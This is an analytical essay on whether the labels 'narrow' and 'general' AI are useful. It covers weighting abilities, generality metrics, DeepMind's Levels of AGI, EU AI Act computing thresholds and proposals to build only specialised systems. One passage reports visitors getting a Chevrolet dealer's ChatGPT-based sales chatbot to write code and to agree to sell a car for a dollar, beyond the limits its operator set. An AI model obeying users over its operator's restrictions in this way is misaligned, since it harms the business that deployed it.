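A leads if the three abilities are weighted equally, and B leads if the third counts for half. B overtakes A when the third ability counts for about 39 per cent and the other two share the rest equally. Better tests would not settle which system is ahead, because both sides can agree on all six scores and still disagree about how much the third ability matters.

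The ranking also depends on the kind of average. In an ordinary average, a high score can make up for a low one. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, falls further when one score is low. It gives A 44 and B 60, so B leads even though the three abilities count equally.

People who have a particular job in mind can weight tasks by how much they matter for that job. A translation agency, for example, has no reason to give chess any weight. Its weights would make sense for its own purpose, but they would not produce a scale of intelligence in general.

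### One task or thousands?

Before weighting tasks, one has to decide what counts as one task, which is difficult for language models. According to The Yale Review, a model in training receives text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model to make the actual word more probable. If we count tasks by training goal, a language model has one task and is as narrow as a chess program.

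But what it takes to predict the next word depends on the text. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" is likely and "grapes" is not. In other texts the next word is the answer to a sum, the French for "bridge" or the name of the murderer in a detective story. If we count tasks by what a system needs in order to do them well, next-word prediction is thousands of tasks.

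The number of things a model can do is more useful for judging its breadth than the number of objectives it was trained on, because the objectives describe how it got its abilities. Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, but that does not mean people can do only one thing. Developers also train chatbots on conversations, instructions and people's preferences between answers, so next-word prediction is only part of their training.

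The way tasks are divided can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. A program with full marks in mathematics and none in reading averages 50 per cent over the two subjects. If an examiner splits mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, the average rises to 83 per cent, because mathematics now counts as five subjects out of six. The usual definition of narrow AI has the same problem, because whether a system performs "a small family of tasks" depends on how the tasks are divided.

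### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest calling an intelligence "familiar" or "strange" according to how much it resembles ours. The resemblance can be outward, in what a system does, or inward, in how it does it. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, checks only outward resemblance.

Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Most people find a dog's intelligence more familiar than an octopus's, and a college student may find a calendar savant's less familiar than a roommate's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far. Like us, an octopus has a body and looks for food and for mates, none of which is true of AI.

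We should therefore expect strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network gives it an absurd label. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared networks fooled by such images to a "Potemkin village", a false front with nothing behind it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people but don't prove that people lack general intelligence.

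They draw two rules of evidence from this:

- An odd failure on one task, or on a small range of tasks, does not disprove broad ability.
- A high score on one task, or on a small range of tasks, does not prove it.

Current language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, skill at the puzzles in these tests may go with a wider set of abilities, but a model with the same score need not have those other abilities.

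Both rules are sound, but neither specifies how many failures would be enough. A model that fails one reworded arithmetic problem may have a blind spot, but if it fails hundreds of reworded problems in several subjects, its defenders can no longer treat each failure as an isolated case.

The first rule also applies only to claims about breadth. A researcher told Nautilus that a superintelligent system would have to be "superhuman and flawless", and one failure would refute a claim of flawlessness. An airline could also accept that a model has very broad abilities and still refuse to let it plan routes after one bizarre mistake.

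### Measuring generality separately from ability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to measure how general a single person, animal or machine is. Unlike the general factor, this measure does not depend on differences within a group. They call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. A simple assistant that can do a wide range of tasks, but only easy ones, would be very general but not very capable.

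To calculate this, they plot the share of tasks the agent solves, ψ(h), at each level of difficulty h. They then define four quantities:

- **Capability**, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, is the area under the curve.
- **The moment**, M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, is the same area with successes on harder tasks counting for more.
- **Spread**, S = √(2M − Ψ²), grows as the agent's successes scatter away from the easy end.
- **Generality** is 1 / S.

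Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and take three agents that each solve half of everything:

| Agent | Capability | Moment | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all tasks up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves no tasks up to difficulty 5 and all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The three agents would get the same average score, but they are not equally predictable. If the first agent solves a task, it will also solve every easier one, but nobody could predict which tasks the second will fail.

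Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the measure to compare 48 people with 12 computer programs on tests that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that kind but missed simple series that followed other patterns. But in a different test, in which agents learn from rewards, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

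Capability and generality were also nearly unrelated among 496 people who solved mazes, with a correlation of 0.03. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance in their results, yet some individuals were very general, so this kind of generality is evidently different from the general factor.

The measure requires choosing how to measure difficulty instead of choosing weights. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one way of measuring difficulty and a different program under another.

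A language model's measured generality depends heavily on what "difficult" means. If it means difficult for people, a model that passes doctoral exams but misreads a clock gets a low generality score, because it succeeds at hard tasks and fails an easy one. If it means that most language models fail, reading a clock counts as a hard task and the same model looks more general. The first meaning seems better for comparing models with people, but it builds a human standard into the measure.

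Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as average performance, recommend the same kind of curve because a model that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They think arranging tasks by difficulty makes the result stable when the selection of tasks changes. That seems too optimistic, because each point on the curve is still an average over tasks of that difficulty, and someone has to decide which tasks to include and how often. An agent could also be perfectly general over letter series and useless at everything else.

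### A score built from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

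| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
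| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

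GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it is ahead however the abilities are weighted. Comparing a system with people is less straightforward because each ability is capped at 10 points, the standard set by an educated adult. GPT-5's mathematics could be far better than an average graduate's without raising its total, so a strength beyond the human level never offsets a weakness. The score therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers, which is not quite the same as how broad its abilities are.

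Taking the list of abilities from an existing theory prevents a developer from passing by picking a favourable set after seeing the results, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out. But the paper adds that the score measures coverage of different abilities and does not require a system to transfer what it has learned to new conditions. The psychologists' theory also did not supply the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves.

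They gave the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the total depends on how one divides the abilities. Three of the ten concern memory, where GPT-5 did badly. Counting them as one ability would raise its total from 57 to about 65. GPT-5 did very well on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and merging those three instead would lower the total to about 47.

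GPT-5's total also depends on which abilities Hendrycks and colleagues left out. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. If the six counted as much as the others and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would be about 36.

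*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its domains from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. Under this weighting, a model that reasons perfectly but cannot sense or move could score at most 50 per cent. Both groups can defend their weighting, and the shared theory gives no basis for choosing one over the other.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let speed make up for a complete lack of memory. He doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, warning that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure based on coherence. A simple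 geometric mean would be too severe, since one zero makes the whole score zero.

The case of Henry Molaison counts against treating memory as essential to general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form any new long-term memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, although he could no longer live independently. He could still learn some physical skills, so his memory deficit was less complete than the one suggested by GPT-5's memory score of zero.

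Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tasks so that anyone could grade a new model by hand. But in August 2026 their project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later models have no official total.

### The claim that language models are already general

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two computer scientists, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI had already arrived. Their main reason was the breadth of the leading language models, which could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1940s computer that people now recognise as general-purpose despite its many limitations. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* mentions the view that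 language models are already AGI, but warns that AI researchers are often "overconfident" about measuring intelligence in machines.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the case again in *Nature*, when models were much stronger. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test:

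- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third, since few people reach it. They also think that many qualities we associate with human thinking are not necessary for general intelligence.

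Their evidence comes from many tasks, so they follow the rule against judging broad ability by one high score. But most of the tasks at the expert level are academic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that graduate students and professors have long taken pride in such tasks, so academics may give them more weight than other people would. Nurses or electricians would probably list more tasks that involve seeing, handling objects and remembering.

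*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues start with general intelligence and then slip into discussing AGI. The difference matters because "general" can simply mean "not narrow", a standard current chatbots clearly meet. AGI usually means matching people on most cognitive tasks, which is much harder to establish.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole. Chollet objected to measuring skill on similar grounds. The objection is strongest for tasks that resemble a model's training data, and weaker for unsolved mathematical problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised.

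Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as black boxes and judging both by their outputs. He says we do not fully understand how human minds work, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. To show that AGI has been achieved, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

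No machine that works as its designers understand it to work could meet this requirement. If neuroscientists one day explained all our behaviour by the activity of neurons, we would still be intelligent, but the requirement implies that we would not. Saying that a model predicts text is in any case a very incomplete explanation, because it leaves out what the model learned in order to predict well.

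Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for "general". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judged the models of 2023 by their range and called them general. GPT-4, from the same year, scored only 27 of the 100 points that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Both claims can be true of the same model, because showing that it is more than a narrow system takes much less evidence than showing that it matches an educated adult.

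### Are the gaps closing?

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero on only one. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. In this sense, the gaps had narrowed a good deal by 2025.

However, GPT-5's profile was at least as uneven as GPT-4's. With each ability scored out of 100, the standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures how far they spread around their average, rises from about 27 for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5. Some weaknesses improved greatly, but strengths improved too, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A model can therefore improve in most areas and still be as uneven as before.

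Both models also scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. This weakness has persisted. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on its overall index. The model had the highest accuracy the company had recorded on AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge, but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, the tendency to give invented answers. It scored 14 points higher on that test than GPT-5.4, mostly because it answered more questions correctly, while hallucination improved only modestly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also beat it on three of the company's main tests.

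The Yale Review reports that odd failures have persisted as models have improved. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when somebody rewords it without changing its meaning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

However, the gap in adaptation has probably become much smaller since GPT-5. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A year later, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The two tests are different, but both require the player to discover a rule from feedback.

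It is harder to say whether the memory gap has closed, because developers can work around it by giving a model a very long text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. In their view, a long text is an inefficient substitute for memory and will not be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

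People also use notebooks and search engines without being thought less intelligent. But they can already remember new experiences, whereas a model that can't must rely on its notes for everything that has happened since its training. A tester should therefore remove the notes to find out what the model itself can retain, but leave them in place if an employer wants to know what work it can do.

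## Whether the two labels are useful for classifying AI systems

If breadth is a matter of degree and no single scale measures it, any line between narrow and general AI will be partly arbitrary, but it can still be useful. For example, many countries let people vote from age 18, although hardly anyone becomes wiser on that birthday, because officials have no practical way to test each person's judgement.

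A classification is useful when we can infer other facts about a thing from its class. For example, if we know that an animal is a mammal, we can predict that it feeds its young on milk. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems want to know how a system will behave on new tasks, what a malicious user could do with it, how much testing it needs and which laws apply to it. The labels "narrow" and "general" help answer some of these questions much more than others.

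### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence mixes up how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separate the two. Their table has a column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The rows are levels of performance:

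| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
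| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

Deep Blue and ChatGPT don't have to be ranked against each other if breadth and skill are described separately. Deep Blue is narrow and very good, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general and not very good.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at writing short essays and simple code, but still at the lowest level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their mathematics rating is out of date, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score two years later. But nobody can work out a new overall rating from the paper, because it does not specify a set of tasks to test.

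They also left open how many tasks a system must pass. A competent general system has to match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, yet they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks would qualify if "most" means more than half, but not if the required share is 90 per cent.

"Skilled adult" is vague too. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. For chess, the right comparison group is less clear. A program that beats half the people who know the rules would probably lose to most members of a chess club. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It adds that the choice of tests and the power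 to certify results remain tied to DeepMind, which makes some of the systems the scheme would rate.

Other researchers object to having only two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality, the highest for an agent that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general, for systems that handle varied and complex tasks in several domains. Extra categories describe intermediate systems better, but each one adds another boundary to define.

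Under this scheme, knowing that a system is "general" seems to be little help in predicting how well it will do a particular task. Morris and colleagues expect a general system at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", to reach level 2 or even 3 on some tasks. They think it could serve as a consultant, though they would usually want a narrow system in that role to be at level 3. A buyer who knows only that a system is an "Emerging AGI" therefore cannot tell whether it is good enough for a particular job. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers list the level a model reaches on each task.

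In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Morris developed this idea in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social understanding. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. For each faculty, they would then work out what percentage of the adults the system outperforms.

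A buyer could use a profile to see where to expect trouble. For example, a system that does better than 90 per cent of people in nine faculties but only 20 per cent in memory is likely to struggle with some ordinary jobs that depend on memory. Burnell and colleagues have so far published only profiles of imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning and social understanding are scarce. They also do not think that a complete profile could replace trying a system out on the work it is meant to do.

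### What counts as a general-purpose model in European law

The European Union has to distinguish general-purpose AI models from narrow ones because only the makers of general-purpose models have certain legal duties. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and can be built into many different products by other developers.

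The duties exist in large part because of these other developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that builds a product on somebody else's model has to understand the model to meet its own obligations. The model's maker must therefore give these companies technical documentation. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A company cannot look up how much generality is "significant". The European Commission tried to help in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). It decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and chose a criterion that is easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language or turn text into images or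 video.

The computing threshold corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters and a great deal of data. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³ FLOP.

*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP in an earlier draft. The Commission says it raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and other non-commercial groups and were only for research. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models whose training computation met the final threshold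 and another 126 that might have met it.

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it turns out to be good at only a few tasks, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines include a set of imaginary cases:

| Model | Training | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
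|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that cannot do many tasks well | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only makes songs from written prompts | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Model that only simulates the weather | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

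Classifying the chess model as narrow seems right, even though it has ten times the required computation. The song model is harder to classify. The Commission regards making songs as a narrow set of tasks, but thinks a model that makes pictures from text can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It is unclear why logos, portraits and maps should count as distinct tasks if jingles, hymns and film scores do not.

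Morris and colleagues at DeepMind classify DALL-E 2 as narrow, whereas a sufficiently large model of the same kind could be general-purpose under EU law. Both classifications are defensible because they serve different purposes. DeepMind wanted to track progress toward a machine with human abilities, and a system that only generates images has few of them. The EU wanted companies to understand the models they build products on, and many products can include an image generator.

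The computing threshold will also become outdated if engineers find ways to train equally versatile models with a tenth of the computation, because some of those models will fall below 10²³ FLOP without being any narrower. The Commission says it may change its approach and may eventually use benchmarks. Its Joint Research Centre has asked outside experts to work on better methods, and one of the resulting reports is *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

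In the meantime, a model's maker has to judge borderline cases for itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A mistake could be expensive, because the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent these makers its first formal questions three weeks later.

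Much of the Act applies regardless of how general a system is. Its "high-risk" class depends on what people use a system for. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this class covers recruitment, credit checks, border control and similar uses, with duties that begin on 2 December 2027. A program that only ranks job applications is as narrow as a chess engine, but it can deprive people of their livelihoods. Lawmakers could classify it as high-risk because of that use, without considering how many other things it could do.

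### Narrow by training, by ability and by permission

Many of the AI systems people meet at work are general models that a company has restricted to one job. A railway company, for example, might put a leading language model on its website and instruct it to discuss only timetables and refunds. Whether to call this system narrow depends on which of three things the word describes.

A system is narrow by training if its developers prepared it for only one kind of task, and narrow by ability if it can do only a few kinds of task. It is narrow by permission if whoever runs it allows it to do only a few. The three often go together, but not always:

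| System | Narrow by training? | Narrow by ability? | Narrow by permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Commission's small language model | No | Yes | No |
| The railway's chatbot | No | No | Yes |
| An ordinary chatbot | No | No | No |

The Commission's small model was trained on many kinds of text but did not learn enough to do many tasks well. The railway's chatbot could probably write a sonnet or explain photosynthesis, but it has instructions to refuse.

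Permission is the least reliable of the three. A company usually restricts a model with hidden instructions, filters that block other subjects, or extra training. None of these reliably removes the underlying abilities, and users sometimes find ways around the restrictions. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on its website. Visitors persuaded it to write computer code, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. Users couldn't get Stockfish to do either, because it can only play chess.

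Which kind of narrowness is useful therefore depends on the question. If the railway wants to know how well its chatbot will do its job, permission matters most, because its staff can concentrate on testing questions about trains. Someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with the system needs to know about its ability, since the criminal may get past the instructions. Training helps to interpret a test score, because a high chess score from a system trained only for chess is no reason to expect it to be good at anything else.

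European law treats the restricted model and the product containing it separately. The language model inside the railway's chatbot is still a general-purpose model, and its maker keeps the duties that apply to such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the company that builds the model into a product has only the duties that apply to that product. It takes on a model-maker's duties if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a railway would need to train the model to answer questions about refunds.

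Permission to use tools can also make a system broader. If a company connects a language model to a calculator, a chess engine and a search engine, the combination can do things that the model can't do alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this is odd, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

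### Proposals to build specialised systems instead

Some people would use the distinction between narrow and general intelligence to decide which AI systems should be built. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers could provide every useful ability through a large collection of AI services, each for a limited task, so they would not need to build a single general agent with its own goals. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he calls on governments to prohibit systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, but still allow powerful tools that people control.

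Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer specialists, because they expect their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence to perform better. They do not argue that it would be safer. If they draw the line between narrow and general systems in the wrong place, they may waste some money, but a prohibition needs a line that inspectors can identify and courts can apply.

It is easy to classify a chess engine as narrow or general, but much harder to classify a translator. Translating a novel, a contract and a medical leaflet well takes knowledge of courtship, law and medicine. Drexler used translation as an example of a limited task that benefits from broad knowledge of the world. The obvious way to get such a translator is to tell a general model only to translate, but then only its instructions make it narrow.

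This problem matters less for Drexler than for Aguirre. Drexler worries mainly about systems that pursue open-ended goals, and a translator that knows a lot about medicine need not have such goals. To limit what the most powerful machines can do, Aguirre's rules have to limit their abilities rather than rely on instructions, which a thief or a careless owner could remove.

A model that only writes software is also hard to classify. It sounds specialised, but software can play chess, forecast the weather, trade shares or attack a computer network. An inspector would count one task by looking only at what the model does directly, but almost everything that computers do by including what its programs can do.

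Aguirre also proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use. These limits are easier to enforce than a rule about generality, but they don't replace one. The Commission's hypothetical weather and language models used the same amount of computation, so a limit on computation alone would treat them alike. Someone would still have to decide whether to make an exception for the weather model.

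Specialised services can also form a general system when combined. A company could link a planner, a programmer, a translator and a researcher, each narrow by itself, and have the planner assign the work. Drexler welcomes such combinations as long as people remain in charge of them, whereas Schneider expects superintelligence to emerge from linked systems. An inspector would therefore have to check how companies connect their services as well as what each service can do.

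### Bender's objection to the word "AI"

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the confusion begins with the term "AI" itself. In her encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she calls it a marketing term that has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, choose moves in Go, transcribe speech, recommend films and match photographs of faces. The shared name makes it sound as if one technology does all of this, and a technology that versatile would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person. But in her view "these are all separate systems", and even those with similar components were made for particular purposes.

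Bender distinguishes three things that researchers mean when they say that their work generalises:

- A system works on new examples of its own task, such as photographs it did not see in training.
- The same learning method works for many tasks, although each finished system does only one.
- A single learning method can learn as flexibly as people do.

AlphaZero is a single method that works for several games, but it uses a separate network for each. The headline "AlphaZero plays three games" makes it sound like one versatile player. Bender most strongly criticizes researchers who aim for human flexibility and then treat a very large dataset, or a set of several tests, as evidence of progress toward it. She says this has led to unsupported claims that machines understand images or language in general.

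Bender's complaint about the umbrella term "AI" is convincing. Somebody who reads that "AI" can predict protein shapes learns nothing about whether a chatbot will give sound medical advice. Calling most of the systems on her list "narrow AI" would make readers less likely to imagine that one machine does everything, though naming each system's task would be better still.

Classifying systems by purpose works less well for language models. Bender lists translation software and text generators as separate kinds of system, but one language model can translate a letter, summarise it and write a reply. She could answer that the model still has only one purpose, to produce likely text, and that people mistake its output for reasoning. But while its makers trained it to produce likely text, customers still get all three services from one system.

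### "Narrow" in the classroom

Students still learn that most AI is narrow. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a graduate textbook on game-playing programs, that artificial intelligence is "almost always narrow or special intelligence". The title page is dated October 2026, but Plaat signed the preface in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The passage seems to be from that time, so it is poor evidence of what he or other teachers think about current chatbots.

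Spam filters, fraud detectors and film recommenders are widespread and each does one job, so AI may still be "almost always" narrow if one counts the programs in use. That description is misleading for the systems that students use most, and it may not hold if one counts the hours that people spend with each program.

Plaat gives a good reason why researchers chose narrow problems. The rules of a game limit what a program has to deal with, and wins and losses make progress easy to measure. He quotes the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. Biologists study fruit flies because experiments on them are quick, and they hope the results will also help them understand other living things. Researchers similarly hoped to learn about intelligence in general from chess.

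Calling a system narrow also helps students avoid overestimating what else it can do. Plaat points out that when a machine does something that would take a very clever person, we tend to assume that the machine is clever and will do other things well, as the person would. A student who has learned to call Deep Blue narrow is less likely to expect it to give good career advice. The same student may also need a warning not to assume that a chatbot is reliable on every subject because it can discuss any subject.

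### Keeping the labels or dropping them

The best reason to keep the labels is that a chess engine and a chatbot differ in ways that matter to almost everyone who deals with them. Stockfish's makers can test it by having it play chess, and nobody needs to check whether it will write a fraudulent email or recommend the wrong dose to a patient. A chatbot's makers can't list everything users will ask, so they have to test it on a wide sample of subjects, look for dangerous abilities and keep watching it after release.

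The labels are more useful for ruling out tasks than for showing that a system will succeed at them, because "narrow" supports firmer predictions than "general" does. A system that is narrow by ability will fail at nearly everything outside its task. A general system will probably do something sensible with many new tasks, but nobody can infer that it will succeed at a given one. The models that passed doctoral-level exams but misread clocks were general in this sense.

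The two labels are least helpful for judging danger. Sotos argued that even narrow software could threaten civilisation if its single ability were designing microbes. Morris and colleagues classify both AlphaFold and Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI". This category accurately describes how well each system performs and how little else it does, but it doesn't show that knowledge of proteins, unlike knowledge of chess openings, can help people make medicines and conceivably poisons.

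The EU AI Act has the same gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's maker must then assess the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Suppose a company uses as much computation to train a model that designs proteins but cannot produce language, pictures or video. By the reasoning the Commission applies to weather models, this model would be too narrow to count as general-purpose, so these duties would not apply, though other laws might cover it.

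"Narrow" also covers systems that have little in common. Morris and colleagues would count both a spelling checker and a fully self-driving car as narrow, although the car has to recognise cyclists, guess what pedestrians will do, and cope with snow, roadworks and a police officer's hand signals. A city deciding how to test the car would learn almost nothing from the label.

These failures are good reasons not to rely on the labels alone, but the labels can still be used. Lawmakers can classify the same system by its breadth for one purpose and by its use or dangers for another, as the EU already does with recruitment software. Companies can do this too. Morris and colleagues mention a policy Anthropic introduced in 2023 that bases safety measures on a model's dangerous abilities. Such a rule could cover a protein-design system with only one dangerous ability, provided someone looked for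 it.

The label "narrow" would be easier to replace than "general". "Chess engine", "speech transcriber" and "protein designer" are just as short and much more informative, and they don't suggest that a system is harmless. "General" has no such substitute. A list of what a leading chatbot can do would run to many pages and still be incomplete, so people who write laws or plan tests will need some word for such systems.
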